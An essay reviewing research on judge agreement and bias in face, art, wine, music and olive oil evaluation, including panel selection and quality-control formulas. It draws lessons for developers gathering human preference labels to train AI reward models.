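Many researchers long believed that people largely share standards of facial beauty. Honekopp (2006), in *Once more*, argued that they had misread Cronbach's alpha, which measures how reliable a group's average rating is. In a large group, alpha can be close to 1 even if any two members agree poorly. He ran three experiments to estimate how much of people's taste in faces is shared. According to *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, he found that shared taste accounted for about half of the stable variation in ratings. That paper found even less agreement about voices.

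In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) applied the same method to abstract art. Ninety-five women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale, and rated them all again a week later. About half rated the images by their own taste, and the others predicted what people in general would like.

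The female students who gave their own taste rated abstract paintings about as consistently on the two occasions as one would want from a good judge. Average reliability across the experiment was 0.71 for paintings and 0.80 for faces. But two different women's ratings correlated at only about 0.2 for paintings, compared with about 0.5 for faces.

Hönekopp's method turns this into a single number, the beholder index, which is the variance from private taste divided by the combined variance from private and shared taste. For paintings, the private variance was 1.342 and the shared variance 0.460, so the index was 0.74. For faces it was 0.36. These figures assume that a judge who rates everything highly is only using the scale differently. If her high ratings are counted as part of her taste, the index rises to 0.79 for paintings and 0.44 for faces.

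Students with little knowledge of art rated abstract paintings more consistently than Gawel and Godden's winemakers rated wine. This doesn't make the students better judges, because a picture and its rating are easier to remember than one glass of wine among many, and because Leder and colleagues had chosen paintings that differed widely in how much earlier viewers liked them.

Asking people to predict the general taste lowered the beholder index only from 0.74 to 0.68 for paintings and from 0.36 to 0.27 for faces. One group's average predictions correlated with the other group's average personal ratings at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for paintings, so people seem to know which faces others find attractive but have a much vaguer idea of which abstract paintings others like. A developer who tells labellers to set aside their own preferences may therefore get each labeller's individual guess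 about what other people prefer.

In *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) found that viewers shared more of their taste in faces and natural landscapes than in paintings and architecture. Viewers' ratings were similarly reliable for all four, so the lower agreement about paintings and buildings was due to private taste rather than more erratic ratings. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018) suggested that this may be because art and architecture have no clear relevance to most people's lives, so nothing makes their tastes converge. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

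### What draws agreement

The division between nature and art is a rough guide at best, because agreement about the same kind of object depends on which examples and judges are chosen. *Facial attractiveness*, a review of research on faces, reports that private taste matters more when the faces are similar, as in a beauty contest, or when the judges have different ethnic backgrounds. Heymann's comparison of wine competitions to beauty contests fits in this respect too, since a competition that attracts mostly good wines gives judges smaller differences in quality to agree about.

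The question judges are asked can affect agreement just as much, even when the objects and judges stay the same. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated unfamiliar faces twice on several traits. For gender, each person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.87 and different people's ratings at 0.79, so raters shared nearly all the stable variation. For how dominant the faces looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. Raters' lower consistency with themselves explains some of the disagreement about dominance, but a good part of it comes from stable differences between raters.

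This suggests that labellers will agree most when the items differ widely and the question is about something recognisable, such as whether a story has a twist. They will agree least when asked which of two accomplished stories is better, which is the kind of comparison a model needs to become excellent. Asking about twists instead would make the labels more reliable but less valid as a measure of quality, since a story can have a twist and still be dull.

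Agreement can vary from item to item, even within one narrow category and for one question. Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024), in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, selected two sets of four images with the same average beauty rating. Fifty viewers had largely agreed about the images in one set and disagreed about those in the other. When 52 new participants were asked to predict their own ratings, they correctly estimated their average for a set but not how much their ratings would vary within it. If people can't predict the variation even in their own ratings, a developer who wants to know which images divide viewers will have to collect several people's ratings of each one.

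## How order, price and setting change a judgment

Hodgson served judges the same wine more than once, which measured how much their scores vary but didn't explain why. Other experiments have identified some of the causes, including several that shift every judge's scores in the same direction and so produce shared bias.

### White wine dyed red

Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (2001), in *The Color of Odors*, analyzed about 15,000 tasting notes by three wine publications and a winemaker, using software that groups words by how often they occur together. In all four collections, the vocabulary split first into words for red wines and words for whites. The writers mostly named the smells of reds after red or dark things, such as cherries and cocoa, and the smells of whites after pale or yellow things, such as honey and lemon.

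Red wines might really smell more of cherries, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave 54 wine students at the University of Bordeaux a white wine and a red one. Each student listed smells and marked which of the two wines had more of each. A week later the students got their own lists back with two more glasses, one of the same white wine and one of that white dyed red with a grape pigment. They mostly described the dyed wine with the words they had used for the real red, rather than those they had used for the white.

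To check that the dye had no smell of its own, the researchers gave 50 people sets of three opaque glasses in which one wine differed from the other two only in the dye. The tasters found the odd glass in 120 of 300 attempts, compared with the 100 or so expected from guessing. Morrot and colleagues treat this as no difference, but guessing would produce 120 or more only about one time in a hundred. If people either noticed the dye or guessed, they noticed it in about a tenth of the attempts. The two wines probably weren't quite identical, but such a faint difference can hardly explain why students found a red wine's smells in a white.

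The method also exaggerates the effect. The students had to assign each smell to one of the two glasses, even if both smelled the same to them, so a slight influence from the colour could decide every choice. Developers who collect paired comparisons have the same problem. When two poems are almost equally good, a small irrelevant difference can decide most of the judgments.

Twistel, Von Castell and Oberfeld-Twistel (2022), in *How to transform the odor of a white wine*, avoided this by asking tasters to rate the strength of each smell. Tasters still found red-wine smells stronger in the dyed white than in the undyed one. When they tasted from black glasses, they noticed some of these smells in the white wine too, though less strongly than in a real red. The researchers therefore suggest that the colour draws attention to smells already there. The effect may not be limited to students. In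 an Oxford study of 168 volunteers, reported by the NZ Herald, experienced tasters took a white wine dyed pink for a rosé.

Morrot's students only described the wines, so their answers don't show whether colour changes how much people like a wine.

### The same wine at two prices

Experiments with price measure liking directly. In the best-known one, published by Plassmann and colleagues in 2008 and summarised in *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain*, people tasted wine in a brain scanner and rated how pleasant it was. They thought they were tasting five wines, but there were only three, two of which were served twice at different prices. People liked one wine much more when they thought it cost $90 a bottle than when they thought it cost $10. When they tasted the wines again without prices, they liked the cheapest best.

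Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 30 people in *How context alters value*. Identical wines got an average rating of 5.21 at a supposed price of €18 and 4.19 at €3. In a blind tasting a week later the average was 5.03, so the low price seems to have lowered ratings more than the high price raised them. But the blind ratings came from a different day, and if the wines tasted a little worse during the priced tastings in the scanner, the high price might have raised ratings more than this comparison suggests.

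The gap of about one point between ratings at the two prices doesn't depend on the blind tasting. It is smaller than the random variation in a taster's ratings, which had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so a single pair of ratings would often hide it. Averaging a hundred ratings with independent errors would reduce the random variation to about 0.17 points but leave the effect of price at about one point.

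Other experiments have also found an effect of price, but their results differ on how it works. Almenberg and Dreber found that a high price, disclosed before tasting, raised ratings considerably, but only among women, and that a low price did not lower ratings. That is nearly the reverse of Schmidt's pattern, though a difference between men and women in one experiment can easily be a fluke. In *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine*, Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues (2021) had 140 people taste three wines from different price ranges. According to Nestle's summary of the main results in *Study* (2021), tasters who didn't know the prices found the wines equally pleasant, and a false high price made the cheapest one more pleasant. It seems safe to conclude that price can change how much people enjoy a wine, but not that a high price helps more than a low price hurts.

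Other information about a wine can also change a judge's rating. Bodington cites a 2014 study by Ashton in which judges rated New Jersey wines higher when they believed the wines came from California, and Californian wines lower when they believed the wines came from New Jersey. Even judges at "blind" competitions often know something about the wine. In 2019 the California State Fair's scoring forms listed each wine's grape variety, vintage, alcohol and residual sugar next to the space for the rating, so a judge with a low opinion of a grape could mark the wine down before tasting it.

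Bodington also cites an experiment with more than 3,000 novice tasters, in which the colour of the lighting and the type of music changed the ratings. Judges on one panel share the same lighting and music, which could help explain why they agree with each other more than separate competitions do.

### Pianists who play first

The organisers of the Queen Elisabeth Competition in Belgium draw the pianists' playing order by lot before the first round and keep it through to the final, where twelve finalists play, two per evening. *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition* (Flôres and Ginsburgh, 1996) counts how the 132 finalists ranked in the eleven competitions from 1952 to 1991, and *Nominees, winners, and losers* (Ginsburgh and Weyers, 2013) reprints the count.

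| Final rank | Evening 1 | Evening 2 | Evening 3 | Evening 4 | Evening 5 | Evening 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| 5–8 | 8 | 6 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 9–12 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

If playing order made no difference, about seven of the 22 pianists on each evening should have finished in the top four. Only four from the first evening did, compared with eleven from the fifth.

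These numbers are informative because a lottery set the playing order. If pianists could choose their evening, the most confident might choose a late one, and if the organisers chose, they might save their favourites for the end. Late players would then rank higher because they were better. A lottery gives every pianist the same chance of every slot, so talent differs between slots only by chance, and we can calculate how often chance alone would produce a given result. Pianists from the first three evenings took 16 of the 44 top-four places, and those from the last three took 28. If order had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in twenty, so the table alone is only moderate evidence that order affects ranking.

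*Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions* (Glejser and Heyndels, 2001) studied the piano and violin competitions from 1956 to 1999 and found that musicians did better if they played later in the week or later in the evening. This is only partly a new test, because the data overlap heavily with the earlier study's. Flôres and Ginsburgh had also found a much weaker effect for violinists than for pianists. But the economist Tim Barmby says in the University of Aberdeen's *Play it again Sam* that early performers are consistently less likely to win piano competitions where the playing order is random, and that ice skating shows the same trend.

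Glejser and Heyndels also found that women ranked lower in the piano competitions and that Soviet finalists ranked higher before 1990. These differences might reflect the jury's prejudice, the quality of the playing or the way finalists were chosen. The effect of playing order is much less ambiguous because the order was drawn by lot.

We can't tell from the lottery whether late pianists were judged more leniently or actually played better. Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, attributes their advantage to the jury. All finalists play a concerto composed for the competition, and the jurors, who don't know it beforehand, may become less severe as they get used to it. That is plausible, but the orchestra could also get better at the piece over six evenings. To separate the two explanations, researchers could play recordings of the finals to other juries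 in a different order.

A bigger jury wouldn't reduce the order effect, because all the jurors hear the pianists in the same order. Wine competitions could give each judge the glasses in a different random order, which would turn most of the effect into noise that averages out across judges. Adding a few points to the early wines wouldn't work, because the effect doesn't always go the same way. According to Bodington, studies from the 1950s found that tasters favoured wines served early, and a 2009 study found that knowledgeable tasters were more prone than novices to favour the first and last wines.

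Jurors at a piano final can also see the pianists. The Incidental Economist's *How we judge musical performances* quotes Tsay's 2013 report of seven experiments, in which novices who watched silent videos of competitions identified the actual winners at high rates. Tsay concludes that both novices and professionals rely heavily on what they see. But good pianists might also look more assured, so people could pick the winner from a silent video even if the jury had judged mainly by ear. Having a jury listen from behind a screen would test more directly whether seeing the pianists changes its judgment.

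### Does time correct the verdict?

It is hard to check a jury's ranking against the pianists' later reputations, because the ranking affects those reputations. Ginsburgh and van Ours (2002), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used the lottery for performance slots to measure this effect. High-ranked pianists have more successful careers, but that could be because they are better pianists. A lucky slot improves a pianist's rank without improving their talent, so if pianists with lucky slots also have better careers, the rank itself must have helped.

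The researchers predicted each finalist's rank from the slot, then compared the predicted ranks with later success. Ginsburgh reports that each place higher in the ranking added about 2.4 points to a pianist's combined rating from twelve music critics, on a scale from 0 to 48. The researchers also used the pianist's sex to predict rank, which weakens the result because sex isn't random in the way a slot is, and it may affect a career for reasons unrelated to the competition. Still, the result is a reason not to treat critics' later opinions as an independent check on a jury.

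Films allow a comparison over a longer period. Ginsburgh and Weyers counted how often Oscar winners and other nominees appeared on 15 lists of the hundred best films, most of them compiled in the late 1990s. In 31 of the 66 ceremonies they reviewed, the winner was not the best nominee by this measure. *Ordinary People*, for example, beat *Raging Bull* but appears on only one of the lists, while *Raging Bull* appears on 13. Winning an Oscar should help a film's reputation, so that effect can't explain these misses.

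Ginsburgh and Weyers take this as a reason to doubt the value of naming a winner. But in the other 35 cases, the Academy picked the nominee that ranks best on the later lists, or one tied for best. A random choice among five nominees would do that about a fifth of the time, or somewhat more often with ties, so the voters did much better than chance if we trust those lists. The lists also reflect the fashions of their time, so a disagreement between 1981 and 1999 doesn't prove that the 1981 voters were wrong.

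### Medal thresholds and mixed motives

Judges' scores also depend on the scale. Under the rules of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine, 80 points earn a bronze medal, 85 a silver and 90 a gold. Bodington describes an analysis of 8,400 scores given under this system, in which unusually many fell just below these thresholds. A judge who has decided that a wine is excellent but doesn't deserve gold might well write 89. At another competition, which had no such thresholds between 50 and 100, scores clustered at nearly every multiple of five.

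This makes the gaps between scores misleading. The step from 89 to 90 may reflect a firm decision about a gold medal, while the step from 86 to 87 may mean almost nothing, yet an average counts both as one point. Bodington suggests that scores may be better read as a ranking of the wines than as a measure of how far apart they are.

Rounding can also make a judge look more reliable than they are. Suppose a judge's scores for the same wine vary with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, the State Fair figure. Three glasses of that wine will get identical scores less than 1% of the time if the judge scores in whole points, but about 15% of the time if the judge rounds to the nearest five. Hodgson found identical scores in about 18% of triplicates. Some of that repetition may come from rounding, although the floor at 80 and real differences in consistency could also produce it.

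Judges may also be using different criteria. Some reward typicity, meaning how closely a wine resembles others of its grape and region, while others reward whatever they most enjoy. They might agree much more if the organisers told them which criterion to use. Without that instruction, their disagreement looks like a difference in personal taste.

Commercial pressure, by contrast, pushes judges in the same direction, toward higher scores. Some judges told Bodington that competition officials had asked them to award more gold medals to please entrants and attract future entries. Bodington knew of no published analysis of how much this affects scores. If every judge added three points to every wine, the ranking within the competition and the judges' consistency would stay the same, but many more wines would win gold medals.

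### When context is part of the taste

The anonymous blog The Last Psychiatrist (2008) argues that the price effect isn't an illusion and the wine really does taste better, because pleasure depends partly on information. Brain scans by Schmidt and colleagues offer some support, since activity in regions that respond to reward partly accounted for the effect of price on ratings. This suggests that people weren't just giving the answer they thought was expected, but the evidence is indirect because the same regions also respond when people merely expect something good.

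The blog is right about enjoyment, but people also use judgments of taste to describe and compare things. Morrot's students were wrong about the wine when they described a white as smelling like a red. Relying on colour was reasonable, because it is usually a good guide to what is in the glass, but this wine had been dyed red. Most of them would probably have changed their descriptions if they had known.

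Playing order is an even clearer case. No juror would defend ranking a pianist lower for having drawn the first evening. A concertgoer who enjoyed the fifth evening more isn't mistaken about that, but a jury is supposed to compare the pianists, and the draw isn't evidence of how well they play.

Ignoring the context can make a judgment of food or drink less useful. A sharp wine may be unpleasant alone and excellent with a fatty roast. If people will drink it with dinner, a judge who tastes it with dinner gives them better advice than one who tastes it among 30 other wines in a bare room. Similarly, a poem to be read at a funeral is better judged with that occasion in mind.

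It helps to ask whether judges would stand by their verdict if they knew what had influenced it, and whether the people who rely on it will be in the same situation. Price can pass both tests. Diners who see the price on the menu may know that they enjoy a wine more when it is expensive, and be happy with that. A false price fails both tests, and even a rating made with the true price is a poor guide for guests who will drink the wine from an unlabelled decanter.

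People who label training data usually read in a very different situation from the people who will use the model. After forty poems about autumn leaves, a labeller may be delighted by one about a tractor because it is different. Every other labeller who has read the same forty may be too, and a reward model fitted to their choices would score poems about tractors more highly. Someone who asks the finished model for a single poem about autumn hasn't read the other forty, and may well prefer one about leaves.

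## How tasting panels are selected, trained and checked

Heymann thought that wine competitions were erratic because their judges lacked training in sensory perception. Such training can give tasters' verdicts legal force. European law makes a trained panel's verdict part of the definition of "extra virgin", the top grade of olive oil. The International Olive Council, an intergovernmental body, developed the panel test in 1987, and the European Commission adopted it in 1991 (Bendini, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026, *Inter-laboratory validation of newly formulated reference materials for olive oil sensory analysis*).

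### How eight tasters set a legal grade

The International Olive Council's *Method for the Organoleptic Assessment of Virgin Olive Oil* (2024) sets the rules for olive oil panels. Between 8 and 12 tasters sit in silence in booths, and smell and taste each oil from a coded glass kept at 28 °C. They chew a slice of apple to clear the mouth. They should taste at most four oils in a session, because one oil can change how the next one seems, whereas the Californian judges tasted wines in flights of about 30.

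The tasters mark on a 10-centimetre line how strongly they perceive each of several named defects and three positive attributes (fruitiness, bitterness and pungency). They don't score the oil's quality, and they are told to set aside their personal tastes. Most defects have a known physical cause. An oil turns "fusty" when the olives ferment in a pile or the oil is left on its sediment, and "rancid" when it oxidises.

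The panel leader then takes the median score for each attribute, which is the middle score, or the average of the two middle ones if the number of tasters is even. The grade depends on the median for fruitiness and the highest median among the defects.

| Grade | Median of the main defect | Median of fruitiness |
|---|---|---|
| Extra virgin | 0.0 | Above 0 |
| Virgin | Above 0, up to 3.5 | Above 0 |
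| Ordinary virgin | Above 3.5, up to 6.0 | Any |
| Ordinary virgin (alternative) | Up to 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Lampante | Above 6.0 | Any |

The European Union has no "ordinary" grade, so there an oil that falls short of virgin is lampante.

With a median, one taster's extreme score can't change the grade. Using the median also makes the choice between extra virgin and virgin close to a vote. On a panel of eight, an oil is extra virgin if at least five tasters find no trace of the main defect, because the median rises above zero once four tasters find it.

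But those four have to give the defect the same name, so a shared vocabulary matters as much as a sensitive nose. If three tasters call an off-flavour fusty and three others call it musty, the median score for each defect is zero and the oil passes as extra virgin, even though six of the eight tasters found a defect.

The leader also checks how well the panel agreed, using the robust coefficient of variation (CVr):

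s* = (1.25 × IQR) / (1.35 × √N)

CVr = 100 × s* / median

IQR is the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores, and N is the number of tasters. In the Council's example, eight tasters give scores of 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.9, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4. The median is 1.75 and the IQR is 0.7, so s* is 0.23 and the CVr is 13.1%. If the CVr is above 20%, the leader has to repeat the tasting in another session.

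That limit is looser than it sounds, because the formula divides by √N and so measures the uncertainty of the median rather than the spread of the scores. In the example, the highest score is twice the lowest, and the panel still passes comfortably. With eight tasters, the range of the middle half of the scores can be about 61% of the median before the CVr reaches 20%.

The check can also miss disagreement at the extra virgin line. Suppose four of eight tasters score an oil 2.0 for fustiness and the other four score it 0. The median is 1.0 and the CVr is about 65%, so the leader has to repeat the tasting. If only three tasters give it 2.0, the panel is almost as divided, but the median is zero and the CVr can't be calculated because the formula divides by the median.

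### Choosing people who can smell the difference

Tasters don't need experience in the trade. The International Olive Council's *Guide for the Selection, Training and Quality Control* (2024) starts from the view that almost anyone could in theory do the job. The panel leader interviews candidates about their interest and free time, and turns away people who can't express themselves clearly. If possible, there should be two to three times as many candidates as places.

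Candidates then take smelling tests. The leader takes a strongly rancid oil, for example, and repeatedly dilutes it by half with odourless oil. Candidates smell pairs of glasses, usually one with a diluted sample and one with only the odourless oil, and say whether they differ. The group's detection threshold is the concentration at which 75% of the answers are correct, which is 0.39% rancid oil in the Council's example.

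The leader then lines up twelve glasses, each 1.5 times as strong as the next. The threshold concentration goes in tenth place, so the strongest glass contains about 15% rancid oil and the weakest 0.17%. A candidate smells the whole row and leaves the room. The leader takes out one glass and closes the gap, and the candidate returns and tries to put the glass back in its proper place. Each candidate does this with four glasses for each of four attributes. The penalty is the square of the error, so a glass placed three positions off adds nine times the penalty of a glass placed one position off.

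The leader mixed the glasses, so they can mark this test for choosing an oil panel against known answers. Questions of taste usually have no known answers, and this test has them only for the strength of a smell. A candidate who puts every glass back in its correct place has not shown that they can tell which of two faultless oils is better.

### Two numbers for every taster

Panel leaders keep checking tasters after they join. The International Olive Council's *Internal Quality Control Guidelines for Sensory Laboratories* (2025) recommend serving blind replicates on every tasting day and calculating two numbers for each taster from 6 to 10 duplicated oils. The precision number measures how far tasters depart from their own earlier scores, and the deviation number how far they depart from the panel:

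PN = Σ(x₁ − x₂)² / n

DN = Σ(x − panel median)² / n

Here x₁ and x₂ are the taster's two scores for the same oil, n is the number of duplicated oils, and x is the taster's score from whichever tasting the laboratory chose in advance. A taster needs more training if either number exceeds 2.0. The Council gives this example, which uses the second tasting for the DN.

| Oil | Taster, first | Taster, second | Panel median, second |
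|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| M2 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| M3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| M4 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| M5 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| M6 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The squared differences between the taster's own scores add up to 1.31, so the PN is 1.31/6, or 0.22. The squared differences from the panel add up to 1.00, so the DN is 0.17. Both are far below the limit. But this taster scored below the panel on all six oils, by about 0.4 on average, and the DN can't show that because squaring removes the minus signs. The Council therefore also wants laboratories to plot the results on charts over time, where a consistent bias in one direction is visible.

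The two numbers have to be read together. Someone who wrote 3.6 for every oil without tasting any would have a perfect PN of 0. Their DN for these six oils would be 2.01, just over the limit. With more similar oils they would pass both tests, so the replicates should cover a wide range of intensities, as the Council recommends.

If a judge's errors are independent, the expected PN is twice the square of the judge's standard deviation, so the limit of 2.0 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.0 on the 10-point scale. Hodgson's wine judges had a pooled standard deviation of 3.6 on a 20-point scale, equivalent to 1.8 on a 10-point scale, which implies a PN of about 6.5, more than three times the limit. With six duplicates, a judge that erratic would still pass about 7% of the time by chance, while a taster whose true standard deviation was exactly 1.0 would fail about 42% of the time.

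This comparison is rough. Halving the numbers doesn't make a point of wine quality equivalent to a distance on a line from no rancidity to extreme rancidity. A taster who finds no rancidity in an oil can write 0 both times, but a wine judge has no such natural zero. The wine judges also tasted many more samples in a row, and a minority with widely scattered scores raised their pooled figure. The worst result an oil taster is allowed is 2.0, so the typical taster may do much better, but we can't tell how much of the difference comes from training and how much from the easier question.

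Duplicates can't reveal an error that a taster makes every time, and the DN can't reveal one that the whole panel makes. If all the tasters have grown used to slightly rancid oil, as winemakers get a cellar palate, their results on both checks will still look excellent. The Council therefore wants panels to taste a reference oil about once a month. Ideally, the oil's values come from certification or an interlaboratory test. Otherwise, the laboratory can prepare its own oil and have it characterised by comparison with at least three accredited panels.

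Even with a reference oil, the panel leader has to decide how close a taster's scores must be to the reference values. In another of the Council's examples, a taster classifies three reference oils correctly but scores the defect too high in two of them, at 2.0 instead of 1.0 and 8.0 instead of 6.1. The Council lets the leader accept scores within two standard deviations of the reference value, which would make this taster competent, or only those within the narrower confidence limits, which would not.

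To keep the Council's recognition, a whole panel must also do well in two proficiency tests a year, in which many laboratories taste the same oils. Its result is a z-score, calculated by subtracting the assigned value from the panel's median and dividing by 0.7, which the Council takes as the method's standard deviation. A z-score beyond 2 in either direction is questionable, and one beyond 3 is unsatisfactory. Spain has 22 tasting panels accredited by its national accreditation body, half of them public, according to Interempresas' *España cuenta con 22 paneles de cata acreditados por ENAC* (2026).

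These checks can also be used for products other than oil. *Enhancing Wine Sensory Evaluation* (2026) describes a program that checks wine tasters in the same two ways, by repeatability and by distance from the panel median. The researchers wrote it while working on a problem set by the authority for Portugal's Vinho Verde wines.

### Examinations that experienced wine judges fail

Wine competitions could also test their judges before trusting their medals. One possible pass mark is Hodgson's suggested weighted kappa of 0.7, which more than 70% of the Californian and Australian judges would have failed.

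Hodgson and Cao then designed an accreditation test, described in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (2013). It is based on the premise that an expert will give similar awards to identical wines. The organiser decides how many neighbouring awards, on the scale from no award to gold, count as similar. For each choice, Hodgson and Cao calculated the probability that a judge would pass by chance.

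A simplified case shows why that calculation matters. Suppose a judge picks one of four results (no award, bronze, silver or gold) at random for each of three glasses of the same wine. All three results will match about 6% of the time. If the judge also passes when the results span two neighbouring levels, such as silver and gold, random picks will pass about 34% of the time, which is far too often for a useful examination. Requiring the judge to pass on four different wines reduces this to 1.4%.

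When Hodgson and Cao applied their test to results from a major competition, few judges passed, and many who failed had vast experience in the wine industry. They concluded that experts may be unable to judge consistently in a competition. That seems more plausible than widespread false claims of expertise in the industry, but the test can't show whether judges failed because they lacked ability or because the task was too hard, such as scoring 30 wines in a row.

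Organisers could still invite only the judges who pass, or give them more weight. This would help only if the same judges passed again the next year, but at the State Fair consistency in one year didn't predict consistency in the next. An oil taster who fails can practise again on reference oils, but a wine judge has no equivalent because no wine has an overall score that everyone accepts as correct.

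### Training towards a target

Trainers can, however, create a target for more specific judgments about wine, such as how bitter it is. In the feedback calibration method, an experienced panel scores a set of products on each attribute. The panel's average scores become the targets, and any score within a range around the target counts as correct. When trainees score a product, a screen immediately shows whether they were inside the range and, if not, how far off they were.

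Findlay, Castura and Lesschaeve (2007), in *Feedback calibration*, tested the method with 16 novices and 20 red wines. After ten two-hour sessions together, the novices split by lottery into two panels. One got the immediate feedback on screen, and the other got a conventional discussion of its performance at the end of each session. Over three weeks of daily tasting, both panels moved closer to the targets at a similar rate.

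So the software did about as well as the usual debriefing, which makes it useful to a laboratory without a good trainer. *Feedback Calibration* (2018), a set of slides on the same study by Findlay, Castura and Lesschaeve, adds that the method can cut training times significantly, which is hard to reconcile with the two panels learning equally fast. The slides list Findlay and Castura as employees of Compusense, which sells sensory-testing software.

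The experiment had no panel without feedback, so it doesn't show how much the feedback contributed. People can also improve through exposure alone. In an older experiment by Walk, tasters got better at telling whether two wines were the same, with or without feedback.

*A Comparison of Two Sensory Panels* (Elgaard, Mielby and colleagues, 2019) mentions Walk's experiment and examines where the targets should come from. The researchers randomly divided 17 people into two panels and trained both on beer, with immediate feedback. One panel's targets came from an expert beer panel and never changed, while the other panel's target was its own average from the previous session.

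Throughout training, the panel that used its own average as its target scored closer to its targets, and with less spread, than the panel with fixed targets. In the final tasting it was also more repeatable on most attributes. But it had settled on the wrong scores for some attributes, if the expert panel was right. It rated the malty flavour of Carlsberg at 30 to 35 on a 100-point scale, where the experts' target was 60. The panel with fixed targets was moving towards 60 by the end. For the overall flavour of another beer, the panel using its own average moved further from the experts as training went on.

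This matters less for comparisons than for absolute scores. Both panels could tell the five beers apart about equally well in the final tasting and placed them in nearly the same positions relative to each other. The similarity between their maps of the beers was 0.92, where 1 means identical. Elgaard and colleagues suspect that the panels' descriptions of the beers would differ more with longer training, but they didn't test this. The panels also trained at different times of day, which may explain some of the difference in their consistency.

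The experts' targets are only averages from another panel, and such averages can change. Bendini and colleagues had 12 panels smell two reference materials, made by adding chemicals to refined olive oil so that it smelled winey or rancid. For each material, 10 of the 12 panels had a satisfactory z-score against the group median. But the group medians were 3.9 for the winey material and 5.8 for the rancid one. Six panels had earlier scored the same dilutions at 2.5 and 3.0.

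A panel that scored the rancid material exactly at the new median would have a z-score of 4 against the earlier value, well into the unsatisfactory range. Bendini and colleagues suggest that the refined oil may have turned rancid during storage and shipping, in which case the panels were right and the old target was wrong. Two natural oils tasted alongside it kept nearly the same values as before, which fits this explanation, but the panels had been told those earlier values, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Without another way to measure the smell, nobody can tell from the z-scores whether the material or the panels had changed.

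### Oils near the line

Trained panels still disagree about real oils, and producers lose money when they do. Vilcon, an agribusiness consultancy, had a notary prepare 36 coded samples and sent them to 28 laboratories approved by the International Olive Council. Olive Oil Times' *Study Links €1.1 B in Losses to Tasting-Panel Variability in Spain* reports that 33 of the samples were officially classified as extra virgin and that the panels downgraded 7 of them to virgin.

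The laboratories disagreed mostly about oils near the threshold. For oils that were only just extra virgin, nearly half of the individual assessments gave the grade as virgin. The laboratories agreed almost completely on very fruity oils without defects.

This is what we should expect from a vote with a sharp cut-off. Suppose each of eight tasters independently has a 5% chance of perceiving a defect in a clean oil. Four or more will perceive it in fewer than one in 2,000 tastings. If each taster's chance is 40%, four or more will perceive it about 41% of the time, and two equally good panels will give the oil different grades about 48% of the time. Better training would reduce the number of oils on which good panels often disagree, but wouldn't eliminate them.

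An appeal doesn't help the owner of such an oil much. If a panel refuses to confirm the declared grade, the owner can ask for assessments by two other panels, and the grade stands only if both confirm it. The doubtful oil in this example would pass both panels about 35% of the time.

Vilcon's chief executive told the newspaper that the errors always count against borderline extra virgin oils. But 33 of the 36 samples were officially extra virgin, so almost any disagreement had to appear as a downgrade. If Vilcon had sent out borderline virgin oils, some panels would probably have upgraded them. The official classifications also depended on tasting, so a conflict between two verdicts doesn't show which one was wrong. The consultancy estimates that Spanish growers lost €1.148 billion in a decade because extra virgin oil was sold as virgin, but this leaves out any gains from mistakes in the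 growers' favour.

Earlier critics of the test also had a stake in its results. In 2018, associations of Spanish bottlers and exporters commissioned a study from PricewaterhouseCoopers, which found 30% variability between panels in extra virgin classifications and called the test an inappropriate form of quality control.

Barbieri, Brkić Bubola and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Alignment and Proficiency of Virgin Olive Oil Sensory Panels*. Six panels from six countries tasted 334 commercial oils, and at least four panels agreed on both the grade and the main attribute of 289 (87%). The panels then practised on reference oils and tasted the other 45 again without knowing what they had disagreed about, which raised the number of classified oils to 329.

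The second figure is probably flattering. The panels retasted only the oils on which they had disagreed, so the second round could create new agreements but couldn't undo any old ones. Some of those 45 oils would have reached four votes on another try without any practice. And four votes out of six still leaves room for two panels to put the oil in a different grade. Even so, 87% at the first attempt, on a set that included borderline oils, is a level of agreement that wine competitions don't approach. (Barbieri and colleagues also cite a smaller study, by Circi and colleagues, in which nine panels judged 16 commercial oils. It found that the method works for extremely good oils but not for ordinary ones.)

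### The price of a narrower question

Oil panels owe much of their reliability to being asked almost entirely about what is present in an oil. People agree much more about whether something is present than about how good it is. Two oils with fruitiness of 2 and 7 are both extra virgin if neither has a defect, and the grade doesn't show which one tastes better. Bitterness doesn't affect the grade, although it could easily determine whether someone enjoys the oil on a salad.

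Developers could narrow their questions about fiction in the same way. They could use sample passages to train readers to mark named faults, such as a contradiction in the plot or a character who knows something she couldn't have learned, and include duplicates to compute a PN. The readers' marks would probably become quite consistent, and a model trained on them should make fewer of those mistakes. But a story without these faults can still be dull, as can a story with a twist.

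Checking readers against reference answers can also turn the private taste of the staff who write those answers into a shared bias. Suppose the staff like short sentences. A reader who prefers long ones will have a high DN, and will either learn to give the expected answers or lose the job. The remaining readers will agree more, but only because the developer has removed the preference for long sentences. Their agreement would not show that short sentences are better.

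An olive oil panel's judgment can be checked against other evidence. A producer may know that the olives lay in a heap for a week, and Barbieri's project is linking defects to molecules that a laboratory can measure when panels disagree. If an entire panel missed a fusty oil, that evidence could reveal the mistake. A developer whose readers all prefer short sentences can ask other readers, but has no comparable laboratory test for whether a sentence is good.

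## How much combining judges can recover

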